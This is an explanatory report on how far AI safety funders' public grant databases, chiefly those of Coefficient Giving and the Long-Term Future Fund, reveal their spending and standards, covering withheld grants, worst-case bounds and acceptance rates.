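# What published grants can and cannot show about AI safety funders' decisions

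## What do AI safety funders publish about their grants?

AI safety funders are the foundations, pooled funds and advisers to wealthy donors that pay for work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. This work includes technical research, policy, training programmes, and the offices and fellowships that support them. Most of these funders publish at least some of their grants, usually in a database that lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and purpose in brief. Outsiders have little other information, so they use these lists to work out what a funder cares about, how high its standards are and whether it chooses well.

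### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest AI safety funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises major donors and also runs a few funds. It directed over $50 million in 2025, including money for work on nuclear weapons, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It expected its 2025 round to distribute $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

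The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, many of them to individuals and new projects. In August 2026 its managers announced that it would close, and EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, launched a successor called the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. Manifund, a website where projects raise money publicly, has moved $18 million to 520 projects. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave around $30 million in 2025 for work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare, according to an estimate in EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to act quickly, and has raised more than $30 million, according to its profile page, Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*.

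### The path of a grant

Suppose a small American nonprofit needs $250,000 to build tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member would probably start the process, without an application from the nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. In the first, "Strong Interest", a grant investigator spots a possible recipient, talks to its people and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees this way and only occasionally runs an open call for proposals. It makes the open calls public, but not the investigator's conversations and notes or the names of the groups the investigator looked at and dropped.

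Other funders depend more on applications. The Transformative AI Fund accepts them at any time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also accepts them, but according to its call for 2026, applicants can be sure of a place in the main round only after winning a Speculation Grant, a quicker award made outside that round. SFF also makes some grants without applications, through an Initiative Committee it introduced in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

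Funders that take applications screen them and turn some down without a full evaluation, usually because they fall outside the funder's scope. This is called a desk rejection. The funder may later publish a summary figure. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's payout report for the sixteen months to that April, gave one acceptance rate that counted desk rejections and another that did not.

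Coefficient Giving investigates a nonprofit if senior staff agree that it deserves a closer look. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the nonprofit's time. The investigator asks why the project would matter, what could go wrong and what the group would do with a smaller or larger sum. Longview's staff also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. They consider this early in the investigation, along with the grant's likely failures and the record of similar work, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*.

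After investigating a grant, Longview writes a report for its donors if at least two of its staff regard the opportunity as exceptional. The report includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what the grant will achieve. An outsider with many of these reports could check the predictions against what happened, but Longview writes them for its donors. At Coefficient Giving, the equivalent write-up goes to the investigator's manager and to senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two.

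Coefficient Giving calls this decision "conditional approval", but over 99.5% of the grants that reach it go on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. A renewal for a similar sum can skip the first stage, and certain senior staff have a small pool for "discretionary" grants outside the standard approval process.

Legal checks and payment come next. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits other than universities and 76 days for universities abroad. Coefficient Giving prefers grantees to keep the news private until the money arrives, and then emails them to confirm that the grant is public, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. An entry in the database typically follows within a few months of the grant, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The time between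 approval and that entry is the publication lag. By the time the nonprofit appears in the database, six months may have passed since its first conversation with the investigator.

After a grant is paid, the investigator commonly checks in every six months, by telephone or with a form, though smaller grants may get no check-in. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default, and legally required reports can go to another organization. For example, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays some of the grants, collects reports that Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see, and Coefficient Giving advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. The public sees this stage mostly through renewals, because each renewal is a new grant with a new date and amount. If the funder decides against renewing, the list looks the same as if the project had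 finished.

### Recommending a grant and paying for it

The organisation that chooses a grant is often different from the one that pays it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that Coefficient Giving LLC, the company that employs its grant investigators, recommends grants but does not make them. Another organisation does its own legal checks and sends the money. This may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (a social welfare organisation, which American tax law treats as a separate category from a charity) or a donor-advised fund. A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money and then advises the charity where to send it. A grantee that has dealt only with Coefficient Giving may therefore get its money from an organisation with a different name.

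Given the 99.5% figure, the split at Coefficient Giving is mostly a matter of legal form. It matters more at Longview, where the philanthropists still have to approve what the staff propose. SFF falls between the two. In its 2025 round, twelve "Recommenders" advised Tallinn. He and the Recommenders each estimated numerically how much good more money would do at each organisation, and SFF's procedure, the S-Process, turned the estimates into recommended amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists "most" of the results and warns that some might never become grants, if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete.

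The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a list of grants with separate columns for the donor, the organisation that does the work and the charity that legally receives the money. For AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, the 2026 round shows $90,000 from Tallinn and $137,000 from Moskovitz, with Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity. A double dagger marks a further $28,000 as a matching pledge, which SFF will pay only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. Anyone who adds up the amounts without reading the footnote will count this conditional money as given. Because the list includes Moskovitz as a donor, anyone who wants to follow his giving on AI now has to read it as well as Coefficient Giving's.

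Even a single fund can have several totals. For the same sixteen months, Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF's total grants at $12.6 million, the funding it recommended at $13.0 million and the funding it paid out at $12.16 million.

### What a database entry contains

The published entries give little detail. Open Philanthropy's grant list for its AI programme, then called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, gave each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. One entry listed $37,000 to SecureBio for "AI Benchmark Improvements", and another listed $1,610,178 to SeedAI for "General Support". The smaller grant's title gives a rough idea of the work, but the larger one's shows only that the funder did not tie the money to a particular project.

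Most grants made between 2012 and mid-2025 also had their own page with a brief summary. A typical page, from Open Philanthropy, described a grant of 359,100 Canadian dollars (about US$250,000) to Trajectory Labs for office space for people working on AI safety in Toronto and for events to build the local community. Open Philanthropy's communications team drafted these announcements after the grants were approved. The grant investigator checked the text, and sometimes the grantee saw it too. A separate, longer internal write-up included doubts about the grant. Open Philanthropy had once tried to write publicly in detail about every grant, but later cut this back to basic information.

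The summary pages stopped in mid-2025. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has its own database, which Coefficient Giving says holds the "vast majority" of the grants the fund has ever made. It gives no figure, and the phrase refers to the number of grants, so the share of the money covered is unclear. Coefficient Giving's FAQ for grantees still states that the website will outline each grant's purpose and the reasons for funding it, but a title like "General Support" conveys little of either.

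A row in the database can cover several grants, because Coefficient Giving groups some similar ones together. Under its old name, for example, it put six hackathon prizes, worth $20,000 in all, into one summary. A row can also be a contract, if the contract served a "grant-like" purpose such as research that anyone can read. Some entries appear late because the grantee wants to make its own announcement first.

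Coefficient Giving says that in rare cases it keeps a grant off the list because publishing it could put the grantee's safety or privacy at risk, or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. The older policy gave the examples of grantees who live in countries whose governments have a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, and grantees who work on contentious political issues, where details of their plans could help their opponents prepare. A withheld grant is one that the funder made but left out of the public record.

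An anonymised grant is listed without the recipient's name. In 2023, Open Philanthropy began anonymising most grants to individuals, while still publishing the amount and focus area. It also removed names from some older pages, so a copy of the database saved in 2022 may contain names that the current version lacks.

### More and less open funders

Longview publishes much less. Its private Frontier AI Fund disbursed $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the report on those grants to potential donors considering more than $100,000. Longview says private reporting lets it back confidential projects and riskier, more ambitious ones. It did publish an annual report for its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor and made six grants in 2025. But Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*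 announces that this fund is closing, with one last public report to come.

The most detailed public source on AISTOF's grants is its Manifund profile, which shows $4.6 million going to 46 projects. According to the profile, the fund has committed more than 150 grants. The EA Forum's page on Macroscopic lists four past grantees, including the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but not the amount each received.

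The Transformative AI Fund has promised to be "transparent by default". EA Funds will keep using the LTFF's grants database and plans quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause and grant size, and write-ups of representative grants. If the fund and a grantee agree that the work needs privacy, EA Funds will leave the grant out of the database but include it in the reports' totals. EA Funds expected to publish the first report before the end of 2026.

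Manifund publishes the most about its grants. Its proposals, evaluations, finances, source code and meeting notes are all public. It distributes some of its money through regrantors, people who each get a budget to spend on projects of their choice. For each of these grants, Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's explanation. Proposals appear on the site before anyone funds them and can stay there if nobody does. One copy of Manifund's site shows proposals at $0 for a platform on which people and AI systems would race to solve puzzles, and for travel to a workshop on biosecurity and AI safety. Most other funders would have published nothing about proposals like these.

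An unfunded proposal on Manifund was not necessarily rejected, because regrantors may never have read it. Manifund's complete openness also affects who applies. It has advised people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to apply to other funders, such as the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy, so its list is complete partly because confidential projects went elsewhere.

Four things are largely missing from these funders' public records: the applications they turned down and the ideas their staff dropped before anyone applied; the grants they withheld from publication; what would have happened to each project if the funder had said no; and a complete set of outcomes. Readers can see where the money went, but only sometimes what came of it.

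## How much giving is missing from the public record?

Some grants never appear on a funder's public list. Others appear late, or in a form that makes them hard to find or count. Missing grants are easiest to study at the LTFF, because it published totals for the grants it left out. Coefficient Giving publishes no such total, so outsiders can only compare its database with the sums it announces.

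### How grants drop out of view

The database omits withheld grants entirely, while anonymised grants appear with everything except the recipient's name. The missing names have little effect on estimates of what share of a fund's money went to AI, but they make it harder to find out how a project turned out or whether the same person had received money before. Some anonymised entries are also too vague to classify. In June 2022, the LTFF gave $30,000 to an anonymous recipient for work on a "key longtermist area", which could mean AI, pandemics or something else that affects the distant future.

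Publication lag hides a grant only temporarily, but it can hide a lot of money when a funder is growing. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is slightly more than it committed to the same work in all of 2025. Because entries lag by a few months, a copy of the database made in early September would probably have missed most of this money. A monthly plot of the entries would have shown spending falling when it was rising fastest. The LTFF's payout reports were slower still, and the one covering January 2022 came out in August 2023.

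Grouped entries distort the number of grants and their average size, though they don't hide any money. One LTFF row lists $115,411 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner but covers payments to five people. The LTFF has also done the reverse, splitting a two-person project on the structure of neural networks into rows of $32,000 and $32,002. Recipient names can also mislead, because small projects often aren't legal entities and receive their money through a charity known as a fiscal sponsor. The LTFF's $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs AI safety research sprints, is listed under its sponsor, Ashgro, so a search of recipient names for "Apart Research" would find nothing.

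Some grants appear twice in the public record. Bergal and colleagues described a $98,000 grant to Jeffrey Ladish for a new organisation, which the LTFF had approved but not yet paid. In the LTFF's next payout report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed $98,000 for the same work under the organisation's name, Palisade Research. One funder's grant can also partly reimburse another's. The LTFF's early 2021 round included up to $200,000 for an AI safety group at Cambridge, and SFF had agreed that the first $120,000 of anything it gave the group would go back to the LTFF. In total, the LTFF expected to recover up to $220,000 of the $1.65 million it reported for that round, or about 13%.

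When a funder refers a project elsewhere, the project does not appear in the funder's own list of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund (LTFF) passed two grants worth $120,000 to private funders in the same round. If the private funders paid, the grants may not be in any database. But a referral does not always lead to a grant. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF sent two more applications, worth $501,000, to other funders for evaluation, and its payout report gives no outcome for either.

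Advisers move much larger sums that never enter a public database of their own, as Longview Philanthropy does through its private Frontier AI Fund. The LTFF's last grants will also be hard to trace. Its managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining balance on existing applications and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that LTFF manager Oliver Habryka started in 2026. The platform expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and several anonymous donors, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost, so a grantee could be public while some of its donors are not.

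### Why the LTFF let grantees opt out

Until late 2021, the LTFF expected most grantees to accept a public report. It showed them the report before publication, and it could leave out a grantee's name or find a private donor to fund the grant instead. One anonymous report from early 2021 still included the PhD student's university and supervisor.

By December 2021 EA Funds had made public reports optional for all applicants. Several people had told its managers that they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some worried about future job prospects, and others might have wanted to get money for mental health support privately. The LTFF hoped to become the default funder for individuals and new organisations, and its managers thought funding more of them was worth the loss of transparency.

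Opting out of public reporting would very rarely affect the decision for an individual or a new organisation, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chance of a grant. If the managers were uncomfortable using EA Funds' money for a private grant, they could ask the applicant's permission to forward the application to private donors or other large funders.

Donors objected in the comments. One thought that paying for personal mental health support was unlikely to be the best way to improve the long-term future, and pointed out that a donor who shared this view could no longer tell whether the fund was paying for it. He suggested that the LTFF publish totals by type of grant without naming anyone. The manager who had announced the change liked the idea, but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories.

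Others objected to the trust that the new policy required. The project lead of EA Funds replied that the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. A commenter answered that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, was recommending the same funds to "most people", who had no way of judging the managers. The complaints became sharper after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, the movement EA Funds is named after. One commenter wrote that, for all donors knew, the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends.

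The managers replied that the trustees oversaw large grants and that the vast majority of projects did not opt out. One of them also argued that a full list of grantees would not rule out fraud, because an outsider would also need to see the money coming in. This is right about fraud, but a list of grants is enough for what many of the donors wanted, which was to see what the managers had chosen and stop giving if they disliked it.

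Charity accounts only partly fill the gap. According to one commenter, the charity that then housed EA Funds named its grantees in its annual accounts, except for individuals and anyone who received less than £25,000. Another commenter expected almost all private grants to go to individuals, in which case the accounts would omit them too. This commenter also looked in the accounts for a grant to Cambridge's computer science department, which should have been listed, but could not find it.

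Some donors asked for a way to fund only public grants. If only a few do this, nothing changes, because the fund can use other donors' money for the private grants. In the comments on the report by Bergal and colleagues, a fund manager worked out when such restrictions would start to matter. Suppose a $10 million fund spends 10% on private grants, and donors reserve 80% of the money for public ones. The $1 million for private grants must then come from the remaining $2 million, so half the money from donors who set no conditions goes to projects they cannot see. He thought many of them would dislike this.

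### How much the LTFF left out

The LTFF published figures for two periods after the change.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld grants | 52, worth $1.41 million | 13, worth $529,819 |
| Anonymised grants | 69, worth about $2.06 million | 25, worth $790,251 |
| Referred elsewhere | 2, worth $501,000 | At least 2 |
| Withheld share of the money | 11.6% | About 10% |

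The 11.6% figure depends on whether the LTFF's total for the first period, 327 grants worth $12.16 million, includes the 52 withheld grants. Bergal and colleagues do not say so directly, but their table of grants makes it very likely. The table has 261 rows totaling about $10.0 million. If all 327 grants were public, about 66 of them would be missing from the table. Adding the 52 withheld grants gives 313 grants worth about $11.4 million, which is much closer to the LTFF's total in both number and value.

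That still leaves 14 grants and about $0.7 million unexplained. Rows that cover several people could account for some of the missing grants, but not for the missing money. Some amounts are also inconsistent. For example, a retreat for the winners of an AI safety research contest cost $72,000 according to the table and $54,543 according to the longer description in the same payout report.

The table also shows that the LTFF must have paid for many of the private grants itself. In the comments on the 2021 decision, EA Funds' project lead wrote that it referred private grants to private funders. If it had done this every time, the LTFF's own payments would roughly match its public table, but they exceed it by about $2.1 million.

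The 52 withheld grants are separate from the 69 rows marked "Anonymous", which were public except for the recipient's name. The two groups together make up about 121 of the 327 grants, or 37%. Of the 69 anonymised grants, 48 were for $30,000 or less. The other 21 made up about three-quarters of the total value of the 69, and the largest was $250,000 for a conference.

For the second period, Zhang and colleagues gave no overall total, but the grants they listed add up to about $4.95 million, so the 13 withheld grants were about a tenth of all the money. The figure of $790,251 for the 25 anonymised grants is less reliable. The payout report does list 25, but they add up to about $1.01 million, with no explanation of the difference. The list runs a month past the end of the period, into April 2024, and includes a $127,000 anonymised grant from that month, which may explain part of the gap.

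### Working out what the hidden money could change

An outsider who knows how much giving is hidden can work out how far it could change a conclusion, without guessing what the hidden grants were for. The outsider calculates the answer twice, first as if none of the hidden money went to the category of interest and then as if all of it did. The true answer must lie between the two results. The economist Charles Manski developed the general method, known as worst-case bounds.

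If *u* is the hidden share of the money and *p* is the category's share of the public money, the category's share of all the money is between (1 − *u*) × *p* and (1 − *u*) × *p* + *u*.

Suppose that 80% of the money in the LTFF's publicly reported grants in the first period went to AI. The LTFF granted $12.16 million in total and withheld $1.41 million of that from the public record, so the public grants came to $10.75 million, of which $8.6 million went to AI. If none of the withheld money went to AI, the true share would be about 71% ($8.6 million of $12.16 million). If all of it did, the share would be about 82% ($10.01 million of $12.16 million). In either case, most of the money would have gone to AI.

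The gap between the two limits is always *u*, here 11.6 percentage points, whatever the size of the category. This uncertainty is modest for a large category, but for a small one it can exceed all the publicly listed spending. If the public list shows $100,000 for some kind of work, the LTFF could have spent anything from $100,000 to $1.51 million on it, so the work could be a minor interest of the fund or a major one of which the list shows less than a tenth.

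The withheld grants averaged about $27,000, but one of them could still have funded a large project. If 51 of the grants had been for $5,000 each, the last could have been for $1.155 million. That is very unlikely for a fund that mostly made small grants, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

These limits also depend on the outsider seeing all of the other $10.75 million. The table contains only about $10.0 million, so a more cautious calculation would treat everything outside it as hidden, including the unexplained $0.7 million. The hidden share then rises to about 17.5%, the range for AI widens from 71–82% to about 66–84%, and the small category could have received up to about $2.2 million.

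Changes over time are harder to establish than a large category's lead, because some money is missing from the public record in both periods. Suppose AI's share of the LTFF's public dollars fell from 80% to 75%. The true share would be between 71% and 82% in the first period and between about 68% and 77% in the second. These ranges overlap, so AI's true share could have fallen by much more than five points, stayed the same or risen.

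Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can do this calculation for its grants, because it says it lists the "vast majority" of them but doesn't say how much the rest are worth. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) tells applicants only that "many grants" appear in the public databases. Even if the databases held 95% of the grants, the other 5% could be tiny or could include some of the largest. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved and announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Withholding a single grant of that size would hide more than ten times what the LTFF paid out in sixteen months.

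### Why the hidden grants differ from the public ones

The hidden grants are not a random sample of all grants, because people ask for privacy based on who they are and what they are doing. Statisticians describe such data as "missing not at random". If 5% of the public money went to policy work, an outsider can't assume that 5% of the hidden money did too.

The reasons funders give for privacy relate to particular kinds of work. Coefficient Giving mentions sensitive political and legal settings, and EA Funds mentioned job prospects and mental health support. Some requests for privacy involve research that could help someone cause a disaster, but a fund manager wrote in the comments on the report by Bergal and colleagues that these were very much in the minority. Commenters thought that most of the 52 were probably individuals who did not want strangers to find their income or research through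 a search engine, and that some, especially those early in their careers, did not want a public link to effective altruism.

The anonymised grants allow a partial check because their purposes are public. In the first period, 26% of the rows in the LTFF's table were anonymised, including all four that mention a think tank or the civil service. Both grants that mention a think tank in the second payout report were also anonymised. Six grants are too few to measure the difference precisely, but someone about to work in government or at a think tank in Washington has an obvious reason not to want their name publicly linked to a funder's. If these people are also more likely to ask to be left off the public list entirely, the list understates the LTFF's support for careers in policy.

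The LTFF's own rules had a similar effect. Individuals could opt out of the public list with almost no penalty, while established organisations that opted out risked a slightly lower chance of a grant. The withheld grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the rest. Anyone who looks only at the public list will therefore tend to underestimate how much of the LTFF's work consisted of small grants to individuals.

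A made-up example shows how large the shortcut's error can be. Suppose that policy work received 5% of the LTFF's public money in the first period but 30% of the withheld money. The shortcut would put the total for policy at 5% of $12.16 million, or about $608,000. The true total would be about $961,000, with $538,000 from public grants and $423,000 from withheld ones. The estimate would be too low by more than a third, even though only 11.6% of the money was withheld.

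Knowing the likely direction of the error can still narrow the range. The worst-case limits for policy in this example are 4.4% and 16%. If the outsider assumes that policy's share of the withheld money is at least as large as its share of the public money, the lower limit rises to 5%. The upper limit stays at 16% because the assumption doesn't restrict how much larger the hidden share might be.

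The hidden grants may also differ in quality from the published ones. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the LTFF, thought a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology might have been the fund's highest-impact biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three. The fund published his account without naming the grantee. If the grantee had asked for no report at all, anyone judging the LTFF's biosecurity work from its published grants would have missed what may have been one of its best.

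Zhang has also become slightly more sceptical of private grants. He thinks they have drifted somewhat from their original purpose of protecting people with sensitive personal reasons or hazardous research, and that some grantees may now ask for privacy just because public funding can be annoying. Another fund manager disagreed. If Zhang is right, the hidden grants may have become more like the public ones, which would make the shortcut less misleading, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the hidden grants.

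### Coefficient Giving's totals for 2025

Another way to look for missing money is to add up a funder's public entries and compare the sum with the total it announces. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, the public entries exceed the announced total by about $49 million. An outside tally found 226 grants worth about $400 million in the public databases of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building that year.

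Withheld grants cannot explain this, because they would make the public tally too small. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different things. The announced total is for three kinds of AI work, while the two databases are organised by fund and can include grants for other purposes, such as AI policy or other catastrophic risks. The figures may also count grants in different years. Coefficient Giving's announced total counts money when the funder commits it, and some commitments last for years, such as the three-year, $68 million renewal it recommended in 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. If one figure uses the year of approval and another the year of payment, they will differ even if no grants are missing.

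Leaving timing aside, the $49 million surplus equals the money in the databases for work outside the three kinds, minus any money for the three kinds that the databases omit. The databases therefore contain $49 million of other work if nothing is missing, or $99 million if $50 million is missing. Both possibilities fit the published totals, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how much Coefficient Giving withheld.

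Two totals can nearly agree by accident, so an analyst needs to match the categories and dates grant by grant before treating a difference between them as hidden money. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, and they came to $65 million in 2025. Adding them to the $351 million gives $416 million, which is close to the outside tally. The remaining $16 million difference would be the amount missing only if both databases were meant to contain all of the biosecurity grants, all of the three kinds of AI work and nothing else.

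### Counting private grants without naming them

EA Funds plans to count the Transformative AI Fund's private grants in its quarterly totals, which is close to what the donor suggested in 2021. The LTFF published only an overall total for its withheld grants, so readers had to allow for every possible use of that money. If the new fund's breakdowns by cause area include the private grants, readers will know the true total for each area and will need worst-case bounds only for narrower questions, such as how much of the money for AI governance went to political advocacy.

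LTFF grantees could simply ask for privacy, but EA Funds says the new fund's managers have to agree that the work needs it. If this makes privacy harder to get, fewer grants will be private, but some of the people who avoided applying before 2021 may do so again.

Detailed totals can also reveal the size of private grants. If a quarterly report shows $400,000 for AI governance and the database lists $340,000 for the same period, readers can work out that private governance grants came to $60,000. If there was only one such grant, they know its size. This could easily happen at a fund that started with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. The fund could avoid it by using broader categories or longer periods, but the report would then tell readers less.

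The risk is greatest at the start, when there are few grants to add together. The fund launched on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Its first quarterly report is due before the end of the year, so it will cover less than five months of grants.

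## What do unpublished rejections hide about a funder's standards?

Rejections are a much larger gap in the public record than withheld grants. The LTFF withheld 52 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, but its acceptance rate for those months implies that more than 500 other applications did not lead to a grant. Without seeing those applications, outsiders can't work out the LTFF's funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar it will fund.

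### Two funders with the same bar

Suppose two funders score every project by the good they expect per dollar, and both fund every project scoring 10 or more and no others. Each makes 40 grants of equal size. Funder A receives 100 applications and Funder B receives 1,000, so A accepts 40% and B accepts 4%. Their standards are the same, and B's rate is lower only because a smaller share of its applications scored 10 or more. This could happen if B advertised widely while A heard mostly from people its staff already knew.

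In a public database, A and B would each have 40 rows. A grant shows only that the funder's bar was no higher than that project's score. If an outsider learned that A's weakest grant scored 12, A's bar could still be anywhere up to 12. Learning that A rejected a project that scored 9 would narrow the range to between 9 and 12. A list of grants, however long, can only set an upper limit on the bar, and even that requires the funder's scores, which the databases don't include.

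Growth in spending is also hard to interpret. In March 2021, the LTFF was about to approve $1.5 million to $2 million, three to four times as much as in any of its previous five rounds. A reader of the database might have suspected that the fund had lowered its standards. Its chair, posting as abergal (2021), considered this possibility in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, because two managers had left, three guest managers had joined, and the fund had changed how it discussed applications. She thought the old team would have made similar decisions, and that spending was growing because the fund was getting more good applications and larger requests.

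Her figures fit that explanation. Since April 2019, the last comparable round, applications had risen by 42% and the average request had grown from about $50,000 to about $80,000. Those two changes would multiply spending by about 2.3 if the fund accepted the same share of applications. The expected total was 1.7 to 2.3 times the $875,150 of April 2019. Spending could therefore have doubled without any change in the bar, though the figures don't prove that the bar stayed the same.

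Some funders base their spending on how many good applications they receive. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance set no minimum or maximum number of grants and promised to fund whatever met the standard. For its 2025 call on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million, but had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

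A funder can also hold different proposals to different standards. Coefficient Giving's governance call set a higher standard for unrestricted "general support" than for specific projects. The LTFF raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders and employers no longer neglected the field as much.

Managers at the same fund can disagree about whether a project meets the bar for funding. The LTFF voted to give $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that one manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar.

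### Why better grants do not prove a higher bar

Even an outsider who knew how good every grant was could misjudge a funder's bar. Suppose A and B both have a bar of 10 and make 40 grants each. Thirty of A's grants score 12 and ten score 24, for an average of 15. Ten of B's score 12 and thirty score 24, for an average of 21. If B then lowered its bar to 5 and added ten grants that scored 6, its average would fall to 18, which is still higher than A's.

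Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality and have studied it mostly in research on discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed testing lenders by comparing how often borrowers from different groups repay their loans. He argued that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender appears to be holding them to a higher standard. But a repayment rate averages over everyone who got a loan, including people who easily met the lender's standard, while the standard itself affects only the people close to it.

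*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the mistake with police searches. In the example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers, so by Becker's test they would appear to set a lower bar for searching black drivers, even though they use the same bar for everyone.

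Adding the equivalent of an acceptance rate doesn't always solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues also constructed two cases in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The bar for a search is a 30% chance of finding contraband for the first group and 35% for the second in one case, and 30% and 25% in the other. The group facing the lower bar therefore differs between the two cases, even though the search rates and find rates are identical.

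Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that if one group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate than another, it must face the higher bar, provided that the two pools of applicants meet one condition. When each quality level's share of one pool is divided by its share of the other, the ratio must move in only one direction as quality rises. They found that this condition held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, bail and police searches.

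A and B don't meet the condition. B has the lower acceptance rate and the better grants, so anyone using the combined test would wrongly conclude that B's bar is higher. Projects below the bar make up 96% of B's pool and 60% of A's, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio falls to 1/30 for projects scoring 12 (1% against 30%), then rises to 3/10 for those scoring 24 (3% against 10%). A famous fund with an open application form could easily have a pool like B's, with a few excellent projects among hundreds of weak ones.

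The result also depends on how B counts its applications. If 900 of the 1,000 were out of scope and B didn't count them, its acceptance rate would be 40%, the same as A's, and the combined test would be inconclusive.

### What the LTFF's acceptance rates count

The LTFF has disclosed more about its applications than most AI safety funders, but its figures use different periods and different ways of counting.

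| Period | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Not given | 327 paid | 37.4%, or 50.0% without desk rejections |
| 2023 | About 911 | About 196 | About 22% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3%, or 23.7% without desk rejections |

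The third and fourth rows cover mostly the same months, yet give rates of 30%, 37.4% and 50.0%. The last two differ because the 50.0% leaves out desk rejections. Judging by the figures, the LTFF desk-rejected about a quarter of the applications it counted, a similar share to its early 2021 round (33 of 129). Desk rejections went to applicants such as animal shelters, so the 50.0% is more useful to someone with a serious AI safety project, although that rate still averages strong and weak proposals.

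The gap between 30% and 37.4% is harder to explain. Bergal and colleagues reported an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or about 1,190 over the sixteen months. The 327 grants would be 27% of that. For the rate to be 37.4%, the LTFF must have counted about 870 applications, so roughly 300 seem to be missing from the calculation.

The difference in dates can't account for this, because counting everything over the longer period would give a rate below 30%. Some of the missing applications were probably still awaiting a decision, and others may have been withdrawn. The LTFF may also have counted grants it hadn't yet paid. For the next period, it used 159 grants to calculate its acceptance rate but had paid only 141, probably because the rest were approved and awaiting payment. But unpaid grants can explain only a small part of the earlier gap, because the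 LTFF would have needed about 445 approvals to reach 37.4% of 1,190, and it recommended only 7% more money than it paid.

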